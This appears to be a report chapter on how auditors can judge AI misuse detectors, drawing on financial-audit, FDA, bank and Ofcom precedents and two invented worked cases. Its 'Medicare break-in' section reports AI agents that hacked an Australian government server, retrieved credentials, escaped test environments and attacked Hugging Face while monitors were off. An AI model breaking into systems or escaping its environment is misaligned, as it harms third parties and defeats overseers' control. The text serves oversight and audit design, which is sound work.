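If two detectors each miss 10% of cases and their misses are uncorrelated, both would miss the same 1% of cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. With that correlation, both detectors would miss the same 5% of cases, approximately.

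This would distort the two-source estimate. With 1,000 real cases, each detector would find 900, and about 850 would be on both lists. The auditor would estimate about 953 cases and a miss rate of 5.6%, although the true rate is 10%. The 0.44 is only a rough guide, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, because the judges were scoring AI-written text, not looking for misuse. But it suggests that buying a detector from a different company may still leave a lot of correlation between the two detectors.

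Adding more detectors doesn't solve this. In that model, shared components make all the detectors miss some of the same cases, so the overall miss rate can't fall below the share of cases they all miss. The blind spot in the treaty example set the same kind of lower limit. For detectors that each miss 10% of cases, the panel's results suggest a limit of up to 4.6%, though it could be much lower.

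The top grade on components therefore goes only to auditors that share no learned component with the audited system and have their own access to the data. A simple fixed rule can meet this standard, such as one that lists every account that sent more than 100 messages naming an agent on the agreed list. It would miss anyone who uses a code word, but a language model's blind spots wouldn't affect it. Human experts don't share the detector's components either, although they may find the same cases difficult.

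A high grade also doesn't guarantee that the evidence covers all the activity. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. A signature on such a record would be genuine but would cover only the part the software had read. Likewise, even two completely independent detectors would miss a request at the end of a long conversation if the operator gave them a copy with the end cut off.

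### The Medicare break-in

Sometimes an incident reveals a miss. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental internal model, and had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the agent couldn't find the figures, it found a way to run commands on the server, and used it to read internal files and write files of its own. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the access was unauthorised and apologised. Its review found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

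No published account mentions an alert at the time of the break-in. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI went back through its billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the website, using an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the email the next day. Australia's own systems hadn't detected the agent either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why.

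OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly which monitors, if any, covered the run in June. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said the model ran without the full set of safeguards in its public products, and claimed that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. Either no monitor covered the run, a monitor scanned it and missed the break-in, or a monitor raised a flag that nobody acted on. Only the second case would count towards a detector's miss rate, but any of the three would contradict a claim that the operator catches such activity in all its runs. An auditor should ask for the monitor scores from that night, or for proof that there were none.

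The attack on Hugging Face began during cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI hadn't switched on its monitors for this kind of misbehaviour, as Diario TI reports. Anthropic's models also broke into the systems of three companies during tests. Anthropic had real-time monitoring but hadn't enabled it for those tests because of a misunderstanding with a partner, according to a Reuters report relayed by Techlusive's *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent escapes while probing Hugging Face security breach* (2026). Because the monitoring was off in both cases, a lower miss rate would have made no difference.

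The operator's first account of an incident may also be wrong. In its September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). Less than three weeks later, it stated that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. The auditor should therefore examine the records directly, and the operator has to keep them long enough for the auditor to do so. If OpenAI had deleted its records of the June run after 30 days, it would have had no records of that run to review in August.

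Operators can replay an old incident to see whether a new detector would catch it. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, its monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before the real agents broke into Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody has published an independent check. The company also knew exactly what had happened when it improved the monitors, so a successful replay is weak evidence about the next attack. Rahman and Tajdari's chip detector, for example, caught every disguise in a family it had trained on but did much worse on some unfamiliar ones.

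A live detection in September is somewhat better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated, and OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. But an auditor can't calculate a miss rate from one success, especially since the company could only announce escapes it knew about.

Incidents found by outsiders can provide the independent list that a two-source estimate needs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and begun probing the site by 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers thought the activity went beyond what the company had described. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported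 them publicly.

For each such report, the auditor can ask the operator for a record of the same incident made before the report came out. The share of reports with no earlier record is an estimate of the operator's miss rate for incidents that outsiders can see. The miss rate for other incidents could be much higher or lower, since outsiders mostly notice activity that leaves traces on public websites. Even one confirmed miss lets the auditor write similar test cases and have the operator search its old records for others of the same kind.

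### When approval lapses

An audit's findings apply to a particular detector in particular conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors write those conditions down, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. It also proposes extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident. Checking the software version can reveal some changes, but not all.

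| Change | What becomes doubtful | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The operator retrains the detector | All its error rates | Tests on new cases, and an adversarial test |
| The guarded model is new | The scores, if the detector uses the model's activations, and how many requests a violation takes | The same tests with the new model, and the estimate of how long a campaign would be |
| The threshold goes up | The miss rate | A recalculation from the stored test scores |
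| The threshold goes down | The false-alarm rate, and whether reviewers can keep up | A recalculation, and a check of the review queue |
| People invent a new kind of misuse | The miss rate for that kind | Tests of that kind, and a search of old records |

Retraining can improve a detector's average performance while making it miss some misuse it used to catch, so the auditor should compare the old and new versions on each kind of misuse. Changing the model that the detector monitors can also affect detection, even if the detector reads only text and hasn't changed. If a more capable model can give someone in 5 answers what used to take 100, the detector has far fewer chances to flag the misuse.

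A threshold change is the easiest change to check if the auditor kept each test case's score, not just whether the detector flagged it. The auditor can then count how many cases fall below the new threshold without rerunning the tests. But if the operator used those scores to choose the threshold, the recalculated miss rate will probably be too low.

A detector can miss a new kind of misuse even though its weights, settings and hash are unchanged, so a check of the software would find nothing wrong. The auditor therefore has to follow published jailbreaks, incident reports and advances in the guarded model's abilities, and set an expiry date for the audit's findings in case a new method stays secret.

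If every update required a new audit, operators would update their detectors too rarely or ignore the rule. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medical devices that use AI, such as software that detects tumours in scans. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval for a significant change. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another application.

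In guidance issued in December 2024, the FDA asks device manufacturers for a plan that describes the intended changes, sets out how they will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. Updates must not change the device's intended use. If an update fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

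An operator and an auditor could agree on a similar plan. It might allow monthly retraining on new examples if the detector passes a fresh set of secret cases, but require a full audit if the operator changes the detector's design or the model it guards. The plan could also let the operator respond to a new jailbreak within hours by lowering the threshold or adding a rule that can only add flags. Neither change can make the detector miss anything it would have caught before, so the operator could test it afterwards, as long as the extra flags don't overwhelm the reviewers.

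The FDA's approach would need to be stricter for misuse detectors, because people who misuse AI systems adapt to avoid detection, and most of their successes never get into the operator's records. Tumours don't adapt to avoid the software, and doctors often learn later whether a patient had one, which can reveal the software's misses. Repeated updates also give a bad detector more chances to pass by luck, just as trying several versions on one test does. The auditor should write new secret cases for each update, and use a stricter limit the more often the operator updates.

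## Deciding whether to rely on the detector, and how to report it

An audit may produce excellent results on the secret test cases, disappointing results on the adversarial test, and proof that the tested detector runs on only some of the servers. If a fifth of the traffic never reaches the detector, even a perfect test score provides no evidence about that fifth. The auditor therefore has to look for the weakest piece of evidence the claim depends on, rather than average the results, and then choose one of four decisions.

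| Decision | What the auditor tells readers | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the detector | Its silence supports the whole claim | Miss rates within the limit for every kind of misuse in the claim, an adversarial test suited to the likely evaders, proof that the tested version scanned all the activity, and live checks that don't contradict any of this |
| Rely on it for a narrower claim | Its silence supports a stated part of the claim | The same evidence for that part, and a reliable way to tell which activity belongs to it |
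| Use it only to direct further checks | Its flags led to certain investigations, but its silence settles nothing | A false-alarm rate that investigators can cope with, and the power to investigate |
| Refuse to rely on it | The auditor draws no conclusion from it | An explanation of what evidence was missing |

A narrower claim is most useful when evaders can't easily move outside its scope. If the auditor excludes a platform that only hospitals can join, few people will be able to exploit the gap, but anyone with translation software could exploit an exclusion for conversations in Portuguese.

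The third decision needs much less evidence than the first two, because investigators check each flag before anyone acts on it. Even a detector that misses many kinds of misuse can point them to cases worth investigating.

An auditor can refuse to rely on a detector without accusing the operator of anything. If the auditor has evidence that the operator's claim is false, such as a confirmed case of misuse that the operator said didn't happen, the auditor should report that evidence as a separate finding.

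### What financial auditors do with evidence they can't fully check

The International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries use for audits of company accounts, deal with a similar problem. A bank's auditor can't check every loan and may have to rely on valuations that only a specialist understands.

When auditors use a company's own information, ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, requires them to judge whether it is reliable enough. Where necessary, they must obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete. For a misuse detector, rereading the flagged conversations would test accuracy but not completeness.

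The same standard covers experts who work for the company, such as a surveyor who values its buildings. Auditors have to consider the expert's competence and objectivity, understand the work, and decide whether it is suitable as evidence. ISA 620 sets similar rules for experts that auditors bring in themselves, and leaves the auditor solely responsible for the opinion. Neither standard treats a computer program as an expert, but the team that built the operator's detector is much like the company's surveyor. Virologists who write secret test cases for the auditor resemble the experts in ISA 620, so the auditor is still responsible for a wrong conclusion if they overlook an obvious kind of misuse.

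Under ISA 705, auditors who can't get enough evidence on one matter give a qualified opinion if any errors there could be material but not pervasive, approving the accounts except for that matter. If the errors could also be pervasive, they disclaim an opinion. They give an adverse opinion, declaring the accounts materially wrong, only when they have evidence of pervasive errors. If the company has restricted their access to evidence, the auditors ask it to lift the restriction, and they look for other ways to get the evidence. If neither works, they may have to resign.

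Relying on a detector for a narrower claim is like giving a qualified opinion, and refusing to rely on it is like disclaiming an opinion. Under the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), auditors who cannot inspect everything test the company's information and assess the people who produced it. The auditor is responsible for the quality of that work. Readers bear the risk from anything the auditor openly excludes, so they need to know exactly what was excluded.

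### Banks and the models they buy

Banks often buy models from vendors that won't disclose how the models work. In 2011 guidance, US supervisors told banks to validate models they bought by the same principles as models they built themselves. The supervisors accepted that a bank might not see a vendor's code and might therefore have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output responds) and on benchmarking against other models. They also told banks to ask vendors for test results and evidence of how they had developed the product.

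The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The bulletin announcing the change, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), says that the new guidance still discusses how to validate vendor products. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations for validating these products as "streamlined".

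The new guidance is also a weak precedent for AI misuse detectors. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover a bank's use of a large language model to review conversations. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A detector made of decision trees would fit the guidance's definition of a model better, since it uses statistical methods to turn data into a numerical estimate. The supervisors plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, but they don't yet have comparable guidance for generative systems. The guidance is also not enforceable, and the OCC says banks won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

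When a bought model misjudges borrowers, the bank bears most of the loss from the bad loans, so it has a reason to test the model properly even if nobody requires it to. A company that runs a misuse detector has less incentive, because the victims of a missed cyber-attack are usually strangers to it. The April bulletin also withdrew a 2021 statement on applying the old guidance to systems that detect money laundering, where the incentives are closer to those for AI misuse. A misuse auditor could borrow sensitivity analysis and benchmarking from the old guidance, but shouldn't assume that the operator has the same motive as a lender to do them well.

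### Accreditation on the developer's evidence

The UK's scheme for accrediting detectors doesn't require the regulator to test them. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can order a social media or search service to use accredited technology against terrorism or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. The scheme couldn't start until the government set accuracy standards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026), Ofcom had issued no such orders by February. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September, following Ofcom's advice.

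Ofcom's May draft, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), describes how the assessment would work. The developer answers questions and submits evidence. Each answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or appears misleading. To pass, a product needs 80% of the points for its performance metrics and at least 40% for every other objective. It also needs 60% overall and 60% on each of four principles (technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability).

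The 80% is a score for the quality of the evidence, not an accuracy rate. The draft sets no maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) includes sample questions that require developers to report the false-alarm rate but list the miss rate only among other relevant measures.

The sample includes five questions on performance metrics, worth 25 points in total, so 20 points would be enough. A developer that had tested its product only on limited data, with no outside verification, could score 1 point on the first question, which covers overall results, and still reach 21 with full marks on the other four. The final questions may differ, but an auditor who relies on the accreditation should ask for the answers as well as the total.

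Ofcom considered having products in the same category tested independently on the same data, but didn't recommend this in its final advice. Ofcom argues in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) that letting developers choose their own test data is proportionate. It also concedes that even if it prescribed the data, there would be "no straightforward way to know" whether developers had run the tests honestly. A senior person at the developer has to sign off the application, though Ofcom accepts that this doesn't guarantee the contents are complete or accurate.

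So the developer's documents largely replace inspection. One objective covers whether Ofcom and the companies likely to use the product can sufficiently understand the reasons for its decisions, but a product needs only 40% for that objective. Some developers never had access to the training data or to the detector's inputs and outputs. If they have a valid reason for lacking evidence, Ofcom can leave the affected questions out of the score. This is fair to the developer, but the total doesn't show that evidence was missing, so the auditor would have to find out separately which questions Ofcom left out.

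Accreditation is also weak evidence of how a detector will perform on a particular service. Ofcom states that accreditation isn't an approval or endorsement, and only makes a product eligible for a possible order requiring a service to use it. Before issuing an order, Ofcom would consider whether to test the product's compatibility with the service. If it issued one, the service's users would bear much of the remaining risk, either as victims of abuse that the product missed or as innocent people whose messages it flagged. Accreditation gives an auditor a good reason to spend time testing a detector, but isn't enough by itself to justify treating a lack of flags as evidence that there was no misuse.

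### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

None of these rules was written for companies that develop advanced AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels for them, which show how much an auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. The readiness dates in the table are estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor still takes on trust | When it might be ready |
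|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months of queries, with some documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about itself | Already possible |
| 2: moderate | Months of work with partial access to internals, logs and staff | That the sampled areas are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to all models | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
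| 4: very high | Continuous checks, hardware attestation and surprise inspections | That nobody has an evasion method or a way to break the cryptography that the designers don't know about | Possibly late 2027 |

Level 1 might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and level 2 about $1 million or more, while the top levels could cost several million dollars a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that these are loose guesses. The forecast date for level 2 has passed, but that doesn't show that auditors have since worked at that level. Levels 3 and 4 weren't feasible in January, and their forecast dates assumed that large investments would begin soon.

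A closed detector run by the operator could fit level 1, where the auditor can query the system and switch its safety classifiers on and off. This lets the auditor separate the detector's effect from the chatbot's own refusals. An operator that only hands over a list of flags gives the auditor less access than level 1 requires.

The detector could contribute to a level 2 audit if the auditor also confirmed that the company was using the tested version, read logs and decision records, and reproduced some of the company's own tests. It couldn't meet level 3 as described, because that requires full access to all models. But an audit's level doesn't always indicate how good the evidence is for a particular claim. For example, hundreds of secret test cases on a closed detector might give better evidence of its miss rate than a level 3 audit in which the auditor read the weights but ran few tests.

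The levels also apply to companies, and a detector is only one component. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the whole. A company might have an excellent detector on its public chatbot and none on an internal model with more powerful tools. An auditor who examined only the chatbot's detector shouldn't give the company a level 2 rating, however thorough their work was.

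If a company refuses access without adequate justification, *Frontier AI Auditing* says the auditor should make an adverse inference, meaning the refusal counts against the company. It adds that there should be a fair process for settling disputes, and cites ISA 705 as a precedent. But ISA 705 is milder, because under it missing evidence leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, and doesn't by itself prove that the accounts are wrong.

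How strongly a refusal suggests a bad detector depends on how often companies with good detectors would also refuse. Suppose that 60% of companies with a bad detector would refuse to hand over its weights, and 50% of companies with a good one would also refuse because they fear theft. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the detector is bad by only 1.2. If the auditor instead offers to examine the weights on the company's premises, perhaps 50% of companies with a bad detector would still refuse, but only 5% of companies with a good one. A refusal would then multiply the odds by ten. Auditors who want to learn from refusals should therefore first offer the form of access that is least risky for the company and would still answer their question.

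### California's laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on outside audits of AI, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, these organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods, and be independent of the companies they assess. The law takes effect on 1 January and also sets up working groups to help identify safety standards. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

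SB 813 could cover misuse detectors, although McNerney's summary of the bill doesn't mention them. One of its aims is to find out whether safeguards perform as intended, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version defined two kinds of audit, one to check compliance with state law and the other to assess a system against an advanced safety standard. Under that definition, if no law or standard specified how well a detector has to work, an auditor could confirm that a company has one without having to judge its miss rate.

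Both laws are mainly about who does the audit. This helps because an auditor who depends on the operator may be reluctant to report a bad result. But a registered, independent auditor could still test the wrong cases, so readers should look for the miss rate and the conditions attached to it as well as the auditor's credentials.

### A content detector at a cooperative company

Suppose a company hosts a chatbot and wants an auditor to accept the earlier claim about biological weapons, which sets a 5% limit on missed customers. The company doesn't share the detector's weights, but it lets the auditor query the detector, read its settings and logs, and open mock customer accounts.

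The auditor expects that the detector may work better on some kinds of misuse than on others, and decides in advance to report three kinds separately: plain requests in English, English requests buried in long documents, and requests in other languages. With a single kind, 59 mock customers and no misses would be enough. With three, each kind may have only a third of the 5% chance of passing wrongly:

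0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 ÷ 3, so n ≥ 79.8

Each kind therefore needs 80 mock customers with no misses, or 240 in total. Without this correction, the auditor could divide the misuse into many small groups, report only the ones that passed, and present lucky results as a carefully narrowed claim.

| Check | Invented result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests in English | Confirmed flags for all 80 customers | Supports the 5% limit |
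| English requests in long documents | Confirmed flags for all 80 | Supports the 5% limit |
| Other languages | Confirmed flags for 61 of 80 | The claim fails here |
| Skilled testers with a customer's knowledge | No success in 1,000 hours | Some protection against ordinary evaders |
| Skilled testers with the detector's internals | Success after 40 hours | The finding depends on secrecy |
| Company's own platform | Attested software scans every conversation, and 3,000 re-run records match | The tested detector is in use there |
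| A partner's cloud platform | The partner supplies no records | No conclusion |

The two gaps rule out a finding that covers the company's whole claim, but rejecting all of it would be wasteful. The auditor should rely on the detector for English conversations on the company's own platform. The finding also has to state what share of the traffic this covers, which is 64% in this example, because a reader would think very differently about 95% and 40%.

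Publishing the exclusion creates a new problem, because it tells evaders to write in another language. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while publishing a redacted version. Here, the auditor could give the company a few weeks to improve the detector before publishing. The auditor shouldn't remove the exclusion from the public version, though, since readers would then believe that the finding covered all the traffic. A model finding might read:

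> From 1 July to 30 September 2026, the company's reviewers confirmed no flags for biological-weapons requests from real customers writing in English on its own platform. Tests support a miss rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence in the classical sense, for customers who sent at least 100 requests of the kinds tested. This finding covers 64% of the company's traffic and excludes other languages and the partner's platform. It holds only while the detector's internals stay secret, and it expires on 31 December 2026.

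The finding still depends on the auditor's assumptions that the company didn't learn which accounts were mock customers and that real misuse resembled the test cases. The company remains responsible for the languages in which the detector failed. The public bears the risk that somebody used a method nobody had thought to test.

### A chip detector between rival states

In the other invented case, two rival states have agreed to stop large training runs. Inspectors from one state receive power and temperature readings from 10,000 chips at a declared data centre in the other. They built the detector, so they know its code and training data, but they can't see what the chips are doing. The host state controls the building, and the inspectors aren't certain the readings are genuine.

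In tests on the site, the detector reliably recognises ordinary training and several known disguises. With a rule that combines flags over time, permitted work has a 3% chance of causing an alert in any quarter. The inspectors then have to guess the chance that the host has falsified the readings or found a disguise they have never seen. They put this at 40%, so the detector would have about a 60% chance of raising an alert if there were a forbidden run.

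Suppose the inspectors initially think there is a 10% chance of misuse. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability if the detector raises an alert and if it doesn't. The table also shows the results if the 10% estimate is wrong.

| Chance that a forbidden run causes an alert | Suspicion after an alert | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 7.4% |
| 60% | 69% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 77% | 1.1% |

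An alert justifies an investigation in all three rows. The absence of an alert is much harder to interpret, because the remaining suspicion varies almost sevenfold depending on a number that the inspectors can only guess. They should therefore use the detector to direct further checks, and not treat the absence of an alert as proof of compliance.

Each alert would lead to a closer check, such as re-running some of the declared work in a room that both states have secured. The inspectors should also run these checks on randomly chosen periods. If they only followed up alerts, a host that could disguise misuse from the detector would never face a closer check.

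The host could also try to make the alerts useless by running a lot of permitted work that resembles training. If this caused alerts in half of all quarters even when the host obeyed the agreement, and the chance of an alert during a violation were 60%, an alert would raise the inspectors' estimate of the probability of a violation from 10% to only about 12%. The agreement could require the host to declare such work in advance and let inspectors verify it. If the host refused all follow-up, the inspectors would have to stop relying on the detector even for this limited purpose.

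*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that states may need level 4 for an agreement of this kind, for example between the United States and China. Until that level is feasible, a modest finding is the honest one:

> From 1 July to 30 September 2026, the detector raised two alerts at the declared data centre. Inspectors re-ran the declared jobs and traced both alerts to permitted work. The absence of other alerts does not show that the site complied, because inspectors could not rule out false readings or misuse disguised in an unfamiliar way. They reached no conclusion about undeclared sites.

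The inspecting state bears the remaining risk, since it may be keeping the agreement while the other state trains in secret. Its leaders would have to decide whether they could tolerate that risk for another quarter. To reach a stronger finding about the declared site, the inspectors would need their own sealed sensors on every chip and much better results on disguises the detector's builders had never seen.
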